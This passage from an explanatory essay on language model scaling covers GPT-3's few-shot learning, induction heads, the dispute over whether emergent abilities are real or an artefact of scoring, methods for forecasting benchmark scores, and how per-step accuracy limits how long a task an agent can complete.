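| SuperGLUE (average of eight tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense in two sentences?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| RACE-h (school English exams) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP (reading with numbers) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
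| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 68.0 |

GPT-3's score on WiC is no better than chance, and rephrasing the prompt several times didn't help. Brown and colleagues suspected the cause was that GPT-3 reads only from left to right, which makes it awkward to compare two pieces of text, whereas BERT reads in both directions.

Still, GPT-3's SuperGLUE average was slightly above the 69.0 of a fine-tuned BERT, which had needed about 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 saw 32 for each task. GPT-3 had around 500 times as many parameters, so it reduced the need for labelled data but certainly not for computing. Needing so few examples removed the main obstacle for someone with an unusual task and no labelled data.

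### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues said they were unsure whether GPT-3 learned a new task from the examples or only used them to identify a task it had already seen in training. They thought the answer varied by task. GPT-3 could hardly have learned French from a page of examples, so its ability to translate must have come from training. Removing symbols looks more like learning on the spot, because GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

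Later experiments found evidence of both. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples apparently helped mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels systematically, so that "positive" marked the negative reviews. Small models largely kept to the usual meaning of the words, while large ones followed the examples, which is hard to describe as mere recognition.

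### Induction heads and bursty data

The best-understood mechanism is a small circuit that copies patterns. These models are transformers, networks with many attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated sequences. Suppose a story has mentioned Anna Kowalska and the word "Anna" has just appeared again. A head in an earlier layer has already tagged each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, locates the token tagged "Anna", which is "Kowalska", and raises its probability of coming next. Because the circuit relies only on position and matching, it works for names that never occurred in training. Some of these heads also matched items that were similar but not identical, which is closer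 to what a few-shot prompt requires.

In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models suddenly became much better at predicting words late in a text than words near its start, and the loss curve showed a small bump. Models with only one layer, which can't build the two-step circuit that induction heads require, did not change this way. In small models, disabling the heads removed most of the benefit of earlier text. For large models, the evidence was mainly that the heads formed at the same time as predictions late in a text improved.

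However, this sudden change can't explain the sudden improvement in arithmetic, because it happened at about the same point in training for models of very different sizes. All eight GPT-3 models were trained on 300 billion tokens, so presumably each had its induction heads within the first few per cent of training, including the six that couldn't add. Olsson and colleagues' measure was also broader than few-shot learning, since it covered how much any earlier text helps with prediction. Large models gained little more than small ones by that measure, whereas few-shot scores on benchmarks depend strongly on size.

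Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked what kind of training data encourages a network to use its context. They trained small transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels, followed by one more character to label. A network can do this by memorising the label of every character in its parameters, or by finding the matching character earlier in the sequence. The networks learned to use the sequence when the data were bursty, meaning that a character that appeared once was likely to appear again soon, and when there were very many characters, most of them rare. These conditions make labels harder to memorise and the earlier examples more useful. Human language has both properties, since a rare name tends to recur within one article and then not appear again for a long time. When the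 frequencies of the characters followed a pattern like that of words in a language, the networks learned both to memorise labels and to use the sequence.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) later trained similar small networks for much longer in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They saw the ability to use context fade as the networks came to rely on memorised answers instead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists this transience and sensitivity to shifts in the data among the main findings on learning from context. More training therefore may not always strengthen the ability, though large models still routinely learn from prompts in 2026.

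The second revision concerns the role of induction heads. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found heads that carry a compact representation of the task. They recorded the output of these heads while a model read examples, such as words paired with their opposites. When they added that output to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model often gave opposites. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled each kind of head in a dozen models and found that few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the task-carrying heads, especially in the larger models. Many of those heads had begun as induction heads and changed their role later in training. Induction heads do seem to form abruptly and early, but few-shot learning on real tasks builds on them over a much longer period.

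### How people read GPT-3 in 2020

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 retrospective, the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote that the consensus in May 2020 was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. OpenAI had built a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 but got moderate gains on benchmarks.

Branwen had disagreed at the time, in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Like Nolfi's later explanation, the essay starts from the skills that lower a model's loss. Learning letter frequencies and spelling brings large gains early on, and the remaining errors involve harder matters, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer. A model that predicted text as well as people do would have to get these right, so training it to keep lowering its loss should eventually produce something like reasoning.

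Branwen admitted that this had long felt like a magic trick. The argument concerns a nearly perfect predictor, and building one might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models. GPT-3 mattered because it was evidence about how much scale was needed. Branwen had expected the curves to bend by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not bent at 175 billion. Branwen therefore predicted that models with trillions of parameters would be both affordable and useful. Branwen admitted not knowing which abilities would appear next, and had heard of nobody who did.

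Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, argued the opposite in their August 2020 MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They held that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but very little about the world they describe. In one of their tests, a thirsty person absent-mindedly adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

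Marcus and Davis published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They had deliberately written difficult questions, tried them first on a game that used a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game answered sensibly. This was a reasonable way to show that GPT-3 was unreliable, and it did, but the results can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed. Because they tested only one model, they also couldn't find out whether larger models would fail less often. GPT-3 was also trained to produce plausible continuations of text, whether or not they were true, and a sudden death can be a plausible turn in a story.

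OpenAI's own account lay between these positions. In 2020, Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself over long passages and struggled with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. They expected that scaling up text prediction alone would eventually reach its limits. The remedies they listed included learning goals from people and further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for good results. They also suggested that useful systems such as virtual assistants might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions" than as making predictions. This is a fair description of the later agents, but they did not say when such systems would arrive or how hard they would be to build.

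### What the earlier results made foreseeable

The direction of progress was foreseeable. Radford and colleagues had shown in February 2019 that language models could attempt many tasks without fine-tuning, that examples in the prompt helped them identify the right task, and that bigger models did better. Kaplan and colleagues' curves then indicated that a model of GPT-3's size would probably predict text better still.

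The size of the improvement could not have been predicted from the same evidence. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model in its series, so the smallest model answered about 0.8%. If each doubling of model size adds the same number of points, a model as large as GPT-3 should answer about 10%. If each doubling multiplies the score by the same factor, it should answer 88%. GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt. Both extrapolations fit the two earlier scores exactly, but neither would have been much use for planning. The comparison is even less reliable for translation from French, because OpenAI had stopped filtering other languages out of the training data. GPT-3's score of 39.2 was more than three times GPT-2's, but an unknown part of that gain came from the change in data.

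Arithmetic was even less predictable. Models of GPT-2's size got about 5% of two-digit sums right, and their scores gave no sign that a larger model would get them all right. A forecaster with access to the 13-billion-parameter model could have predicted the success at two-digit addition, but would probably have underestimated how well the largest model would do with three-digit numbers.

Some of the surprise came from spending rather than from how models learn. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type because OpenAI chose to spend far more than others had. If the company had released a model of each intermediate size over several years, the public would have seen few-shot learning arrive gradually, with a quick improvement in arithmetic along the way. In the terms used for late 2025, this was mainly a forecast surprise, made sharper by the jump in spending, since the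 loss stayed close to its predicted curve.

The eight sizes also gave forecasters much better data than they had in 2019. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used them to project benchmark scores for models that did not yet exist. People disagreed about what such scores would mean. Several participants in a workshop on GPT-3, described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), expected much larger models to learn more advanced skills from a few examples. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that such models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

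## Why single abilities can appear abruptly while average performance rises smoothly

GPT-3's sudden success at addition became a standard example in a dispute that began in 2022. Some researchers saw it as evidence that larger models gain abilities nobody could foresee from smaller ones. Others argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If abilities do appear without warning, a smooth loss curve gives forecasters little help in predicting what the next model will do. If a jump comes from the scoring, forecasters should be able to predict it by using a better measure.

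### Smooth averages made of uneven parts

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that large models are predictable overall but surprising in detail. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. An average of test scores can hide sudden changes, just as the average loss can. If models jump from 0% to 100% on ten tasks, each at a different model size, the average score rises by only ten points at each of those sizes, so progress looks steady.

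Besides GPT-3's ability to add numbers, they gave two examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, DeepMind's smaller Gopher models scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model scored 60%. But the full model had 280 billion parameters and the next largest only 7 billion, so these results can't show how quickly the score rose between those sizes. The other example is a series of Google models that write short programs. The share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. That is better evidence of an abrupt change, although 13% is still a low success rate.

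Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a developer may not know most of what a finished model can do, because an ability stays hidden until somebody tries a suitable prompt. Some surprises therefore come from too little testing, and a better theory of scaling wouldn't prevent them.

### Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the term "emergent ability". The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. On a chart of score against training compute, the line stays at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then rises well above it. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the model size and training compute at which each ability first appeared. LaMDA and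 PaLM are Google models.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
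| Doing better at maths problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Eight-digit addition, after fine-tuning to write out intermediate results | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |

WiC is an example of how an expert diagnosis can mislead a forecaster. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed on this task because it processes text from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM also processes text from left to right, but it scored above chance once it was large enough.

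Two researchers on the paper sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers, to find out how common such jumps were. They judged 67 tasks, just under a third, to be emergent, including 42 where the jump appeared only with PaLM. Scores rose smoothly with size on 58 tasks, and on 45 no model did better than guessing. The other 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were noisy or unrelated to size. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped, though a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks did.

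The model size at which an ability appears also depends on more than the task. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data may be one reason. Forecasts based only on model size would therefore have been wrong on these 14 tasks.

Researchers use "emergent" to mean different things. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some use it for any ability a model has without specific training, whether or not it appears suddenly. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a model, task, scoring rule and prompt together. This definition allows for the main objection to Wei and colleagues' list, which concerns the scoring rule.

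### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made that objection. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the model must get every one right to score a point. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then:

probability of a fully correct answer = p^10

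| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Wrong tokens per answer | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next, as it would under a power law if each model were a constant factor larger than the last. The number of wrong tokens also halves each time. But the share of fully correct answers, which is what most benchmarks report, rises from almost zero to more than half. The rise comes later when answers are longer.

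A small test can hide the early part of the rise. A model that gets 0.6% of answers fully right has a 55% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, which would make it appear to lack the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption isn't strictly true, but the curves it produces look much like the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, and performance improved steadily instead. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model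 got some answers entirely right. As the formula predicts, the share of correct answers fell by about the same factor with each extra digit.

On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the answer matches the reference exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use these rules, which are the obvious ones for short answers and multiple choice. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared. They also noted that BIG-Bench has about 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families. With some 88,000 combinations, a few apparent jumps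 could arise by chance.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. The average error of autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only pictures reconstructed with an error below a strict limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got the same effect with networks that recognise handwritten digits or characters by giving credit only when a network identified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring caused every jump in language models. The researchers expressly did not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible.

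### Where strict scoring is the right scoring

Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Someone who wants correct ten-token answers will find the first model in the table useless and the last one helpful, however smoothly token accuracy rose between them. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and they knew of no studies on whether people's judgements have thresholds.

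Their argument therefore weakens the claim that jumps are unpredictable more than the claim that they are sudden. In the example, usefulness does change abruptly when token accuracy crosses a threshold, but anyone who had tracked that accuracy could have predicted roughly when this would happen. The same multiplication applies to an agent that must get every step of a long task right.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

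Smoother scoring may not always give advance warning. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three of the BIG-Bench tasks with rules that give partial credit, such as BLEU, and the jumps remained. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because BLEU and a similar rule, ROUGE, also react sharply to small changes in token accuracy, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. BLEU can even be zero for a perfect three-token answer, because it depends on matching runs of four tokens.

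Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers to six emergent tasks. The loss improved steadily even among models that scored no better than chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of right and wrong answers at first rose together as models grew. They separated only at a certain size, and the scores then rose. The early improvement in loss came from giving fewer answers an extremely low probability, and it did not show that the models were starting to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

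The Brier score has the same weakness. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question and gives each option 25% has a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. An equally ignorant model that gives 70% to a random option and 10% to each of the others averages 1.02. A series of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models' Brier scores on MMLU improved from early in training but remained no better than 0.75 until the loss on ordinary text fell to a certain level. Accuracy started to rise only at that point.

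Du and colleagues studied where such jumps occur by training more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. In their main experiment, they repeatedly tested three of these models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks as each model trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in both languages, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. The pattern on MMLU and C-Eval was the same when the team measured the probability of the correct answer, which changes continuously.

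A loss threshold explains why abilities seem to depend on model size. If a developer trains every model on the same amount of text, only those above a certain size get below the threshold. A smaller model can also get below it by training on more text. Du and colleagues cite LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. Predicting an ability then depends partly on predicting loss, which researchers can do well.

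Researchers still have to find the threshold. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and on the four harder benchmarks these models scored close to guessing. A researcher with only those models would have had no sign that the scores were about to rise. The threshold of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, because the loss depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens. Du and colleagues do not promise further thresholds at lower losses.

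Later work broadly supports the link between loss and ability, though loss is a less reliable guide when comparing models trained with different recipes. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they train on the same mixture of text, even when their designs differ. On some tasks, however, performance got worse for a while as the loss fell. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in task performance.

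### Training runs that split into successes and failures

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one model of each size, because large models are too expensive to train twice. A number called the seed determines a training run's random starting parameter values and the random order of its training text. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when only the seed changes.

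Researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, depending on whether the model had learned to handle the longer numbers. As model size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. On a similar counting task, performance rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and jumped sharply for others, though nothing else in the training differed.

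The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so scoring didn't explain the split. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Single-layer models never handled the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, while some runs succeeded once the models had three layers. Most runs of that size still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

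An ability can seem to emerge abruptly by chance, even when the probability of success rises steadily with model size. Suppose that four model sizes have success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and a company trains one model of each size. There is a 54% probability that the models will fail up to some size and succeed from there on. The size at which the switch happens depends on the random seeds used in training.

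Large language models are harder to test in this way. Zhao and colleagues took two existing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of the last layer at random and continued training with 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some of the smaller model's runs learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and others didn't, while every run of the larger model succeeded. These results mostly concern learning a format, since even successful runs often scored near chance, so they are only modest evidence about knowledge or reasoning in full-sized models.

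*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia language models trained from scratch, with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. Abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned the attention patterns that a task requires, at points in training that varied with the seed. This resembles the abrupt formation of induction heads, and it can happen while the overall loss falls smoothly. Forecasts of some abilities therefore need a probability of success as well as a predicted score.

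### Forecasting GPT-4's coding score before training finished

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to predict a task score in advance. HumanEval is a set of 164 small programming problems, and a model passes one if the Python function it writes works correctly. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted this formula to their pass rates:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

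C is the training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. Taking the logarithm avoids the scoring problem that Schaeffer and colleagues later described. In their example, the negative logarithm of the share of correct answers equals the loss per token times the number of tokens, so it improves as smoothly as the loss.

Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is 6.9. If this value is proportional to compute raised to the power −k, and k is one third, then 1,000 times more compute would divide it by ten, to 0.69, which corresponds to a pass rate of 50%. Someone who gave the small model only ten attempts would probably record no successes and be surprised by the later success.

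OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for most other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI's forecast succeeded across a thousandfold gap in training compute, which represents more than four years of growth at the recent rate. But the method needs small models that occasionally succeed, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore had to leave out the problems that its small models never solved. The dispute is about those problems, because an ability might have appeared abruptly on them. OpenAI also published no forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score, which was 67%.

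OpenAI gave an example of a score that simple extrapolation would have predicted wrongly. The task, called hindsight neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds even when the outcome went against them. Among models smaller than GPT-4, scores fell as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Why individual test scores are hard to extrapolate

Average scores over many tests are easier to predict than scores on single tests. *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) used results from 11 model families to extrapolate scores to models with ten times more compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average on a difficult subset of BIG-Bench and 18 for individual tasks. An 18-point error is still better than guessing, but it could make a weak model look competent. At the recent rate, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, so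 averages were reasonably predictable about that far ahead.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how predictability is lost in the steps used to calculate a multiple-choice score. They recorded every model's result on every question, across five model families and 12 benchmarks. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. The second step divides this by the total probability of the listed options. The last step awards a point if the correct option is the most probable one listed.

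On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the logarithm of the initial probability closely tracked compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After dividing that probability by the total for all the listed options, the share of questions fell to 40%, and scoring the answers reduced it again. The share falls because the result now also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of a tempting wrong answer from 1.5% to 5%. The loss on the correct answer improves, but the model now gets the question wrong.

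Using the Brier score instead of points did little to restore the link with compute, because the score also depends on the probabilities given to wrong answers. This qualifies earlier advice from some of the same researchers. A continuous score may turn a jump into a smooth average curve, but it doesn't necessarily make the result on a given question easier to predict. To forecast such scores, researchers would also need to predict how the probabilities of wrong answers change, which the 2024 paper suggests may be possible.

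### Borrowing information from other models and from fine-tuning

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used about 100 public models to study scaling, because most researchers can't afford to train their own series. These models come from different developers, so those trained with equal compute can differ in ability. The paper found that a few underlying measures of general capability account for most of the differences in scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. When plotted against these measures, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve that the researchers could predict from weaker models.

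They also predicted accurately how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents from their scores on simpler tests that don't involve acting. This suggests that agent performance in 2024 depended largely on the same general capability as ordinary test scores, which is some evidence that agents didn't break with earlier progress. However, a model's scores on the simpler tests can only be measured after it is trained, although a developer could estimate them beforehand from compute within its own model family.

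Fine-tuning offers a different kind of early warning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) started with models that did no better than chance at a task when given a few examples. When they fine-tuned models on the task, performance began to rise sharply at a weaker model than before, and more fine-tuning data moved that point to weaker models still. By varying the amount of data, they could fit a curve and estimate when a model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

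They checked the method on four benchmarks where larger public models had already shown the jump, including MMLU and school maths problems. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models with up to four times more compute would have the ability. Compute now grows fourfold in about ten months, so the method gives little warning. It does cover the cases that OpenAI had to exclude, where current models show no sign of the ability in ordinary tests. But researchers must already have a test and training examples for the ability, so the method can't reveal abilities that nobody has thought of.

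### Prediction methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since become more cautious about simple formulas for task scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results and found that only 39% followed a predictable trend. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern entirely. A developer that controls its whole training process, as OpenAI did, may avoid many of these changes, but an outsider who combines published results can't.

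One response is to drop the fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how a model's scores will develop, using the accuracy observed so far and the losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted to the loss. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because it needs early scores as input, it is better suited to projecting an existing series of results than to predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

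Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning to predict text, makes compute a less reliable guide to performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that post-training leads to large differences between models with similar training compute. Post-training on the tested tasks can also make scores look more predictable than the underlying ability is. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports that researchers had not tested the earlier scaling methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. Most of the evidence for those methods comes from easier tests, so it is less informative about the long reasoning that agents need.

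## How small gains in reliability let agents finish much longer tasks

A ten-token answer earns a point only if every token is right, and a long task can likewise fail because of one wrong step among many. An agent that renames a function correctly in 49 files and wrongly in the fiftieth may leave a program that won't run. But an agent sees the result of each step before it takes the next, so it may be able to correct its mistakes.

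### The loop, and why the agents of 2023 got stuck

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a shop's website crashes when it works out the average price in an empty basket.

1. The model asks to read the file that does the calculation, and the scaffold adds the file's text to the prompt.
2. The model writes a short plan. The code divides by the number of items, so it should return zero for an empty basket.
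3. The model requests that edit, and the scaffold changes the file.
4. The model asks for the program's tests. One fails, because another page expects a blank instead of a zero.
5. The model reads the error message, revises the edit and runs the tests again.
6. All the tests pass. The model writes a summary instead of requesting another tool, which ends the loop.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) describe the agent's loop as a rule for choosing the next action from the goal and the whole record so far. An early mistake therefore stays in the record and can influence every later choice.

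OpenAI's WebGPT (December 2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could search, follow links and quote pages in a text-only browser. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on recordings of people doing the same job. ReAct, a method from researchers at Princeton and Google (October 2022), had the model write down some reasoning before an action and read the result before continuing. Developers could set up this loop for a new task with a few worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. AutoGPT, an open-source program from March 2023, let GPT-4 split a broad goal into subtasks and work through them with little supervision. Current coding agents work on a programmer's real files, where tests and error messages show whether a change worked, and developers train the models for this kind of work.

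AutoGPT became notorious for going round in circles. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found the same fault in a GPT-4 model from November 2023, which kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of the 31 failed runs they read. o1, released about a year later, did so in only 2 of 32 failed runs. The comparison isn't quite even, because o1 failed on harder tasks. It also gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. Still, the agent's basic loop had hardly changed. Van Duijn and colleagues (2026) describe it as reasoning, acting and observing, much as in ReAct, so most of the improvement must have come from what the models did within it.

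### From step accuracy to task length

The simplest model of an agent has two assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. As with the ten-token answers, the probability of completing N steps is then p^N. To find the length that the agent completes half the time, set p^N equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides:

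N = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

When errors are rare, N is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

An improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a short test. On 200 one-step questions, the two agents would average 198 and 199 correct answers, and the better one would fail to outscore the other about 40% of the time. Yet the better agent can finish tasks twice as long. On a 100-step job, the 99% agent fails about 63% of the time, while an agent with 99.9% accuracy fails about 10% of the time. That difference can determine whether using an agent saves more time than checking its work takes.

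Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked how fast accuracy on each step must rise for task length to keep doubling. Going from one step to two requires raising accuracy from 50% to 71%, but going from 64 steps to 128 requires raising it only from 98.9% to 99.5%. A benchmark of short questions could therefore show progress slowing while the length of tasks models can complete grows exponentially.

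### A long task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues also tested how real models depart from the formula. They wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the models the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main test used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

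All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, though the task required no extra knowledge. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which contradicts the formula's first assumption.

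Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the text and the model's own earlier errors. To separate them, they rewrote the record of the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It may be a side effect of the ability that makes few-shot prompts work, since a record full of wrong totals resembles a prompt full of wrong examples.

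Earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. At turn 100, these models were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to get the task right rather than to continue a pattern. Another is that the scaffold dropped the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Telling a model to check its answers did not fully solve the problem.

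Reasoning also extended what a model could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once, large models that answered directly couldn't handle more than six with 80% accuracy. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the simple formula, Gemini's step accuracy was 99.81% and GPT-5's was 99.99%, so a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point corresponds to an 18-fold difference in length. That conversion is rough, because a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. Real tasks also allow many possible actions and several correct plans, so success at running totals is necessary for long work but far from sufficient. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one of online shopping.

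### Does an agent have a half-life?

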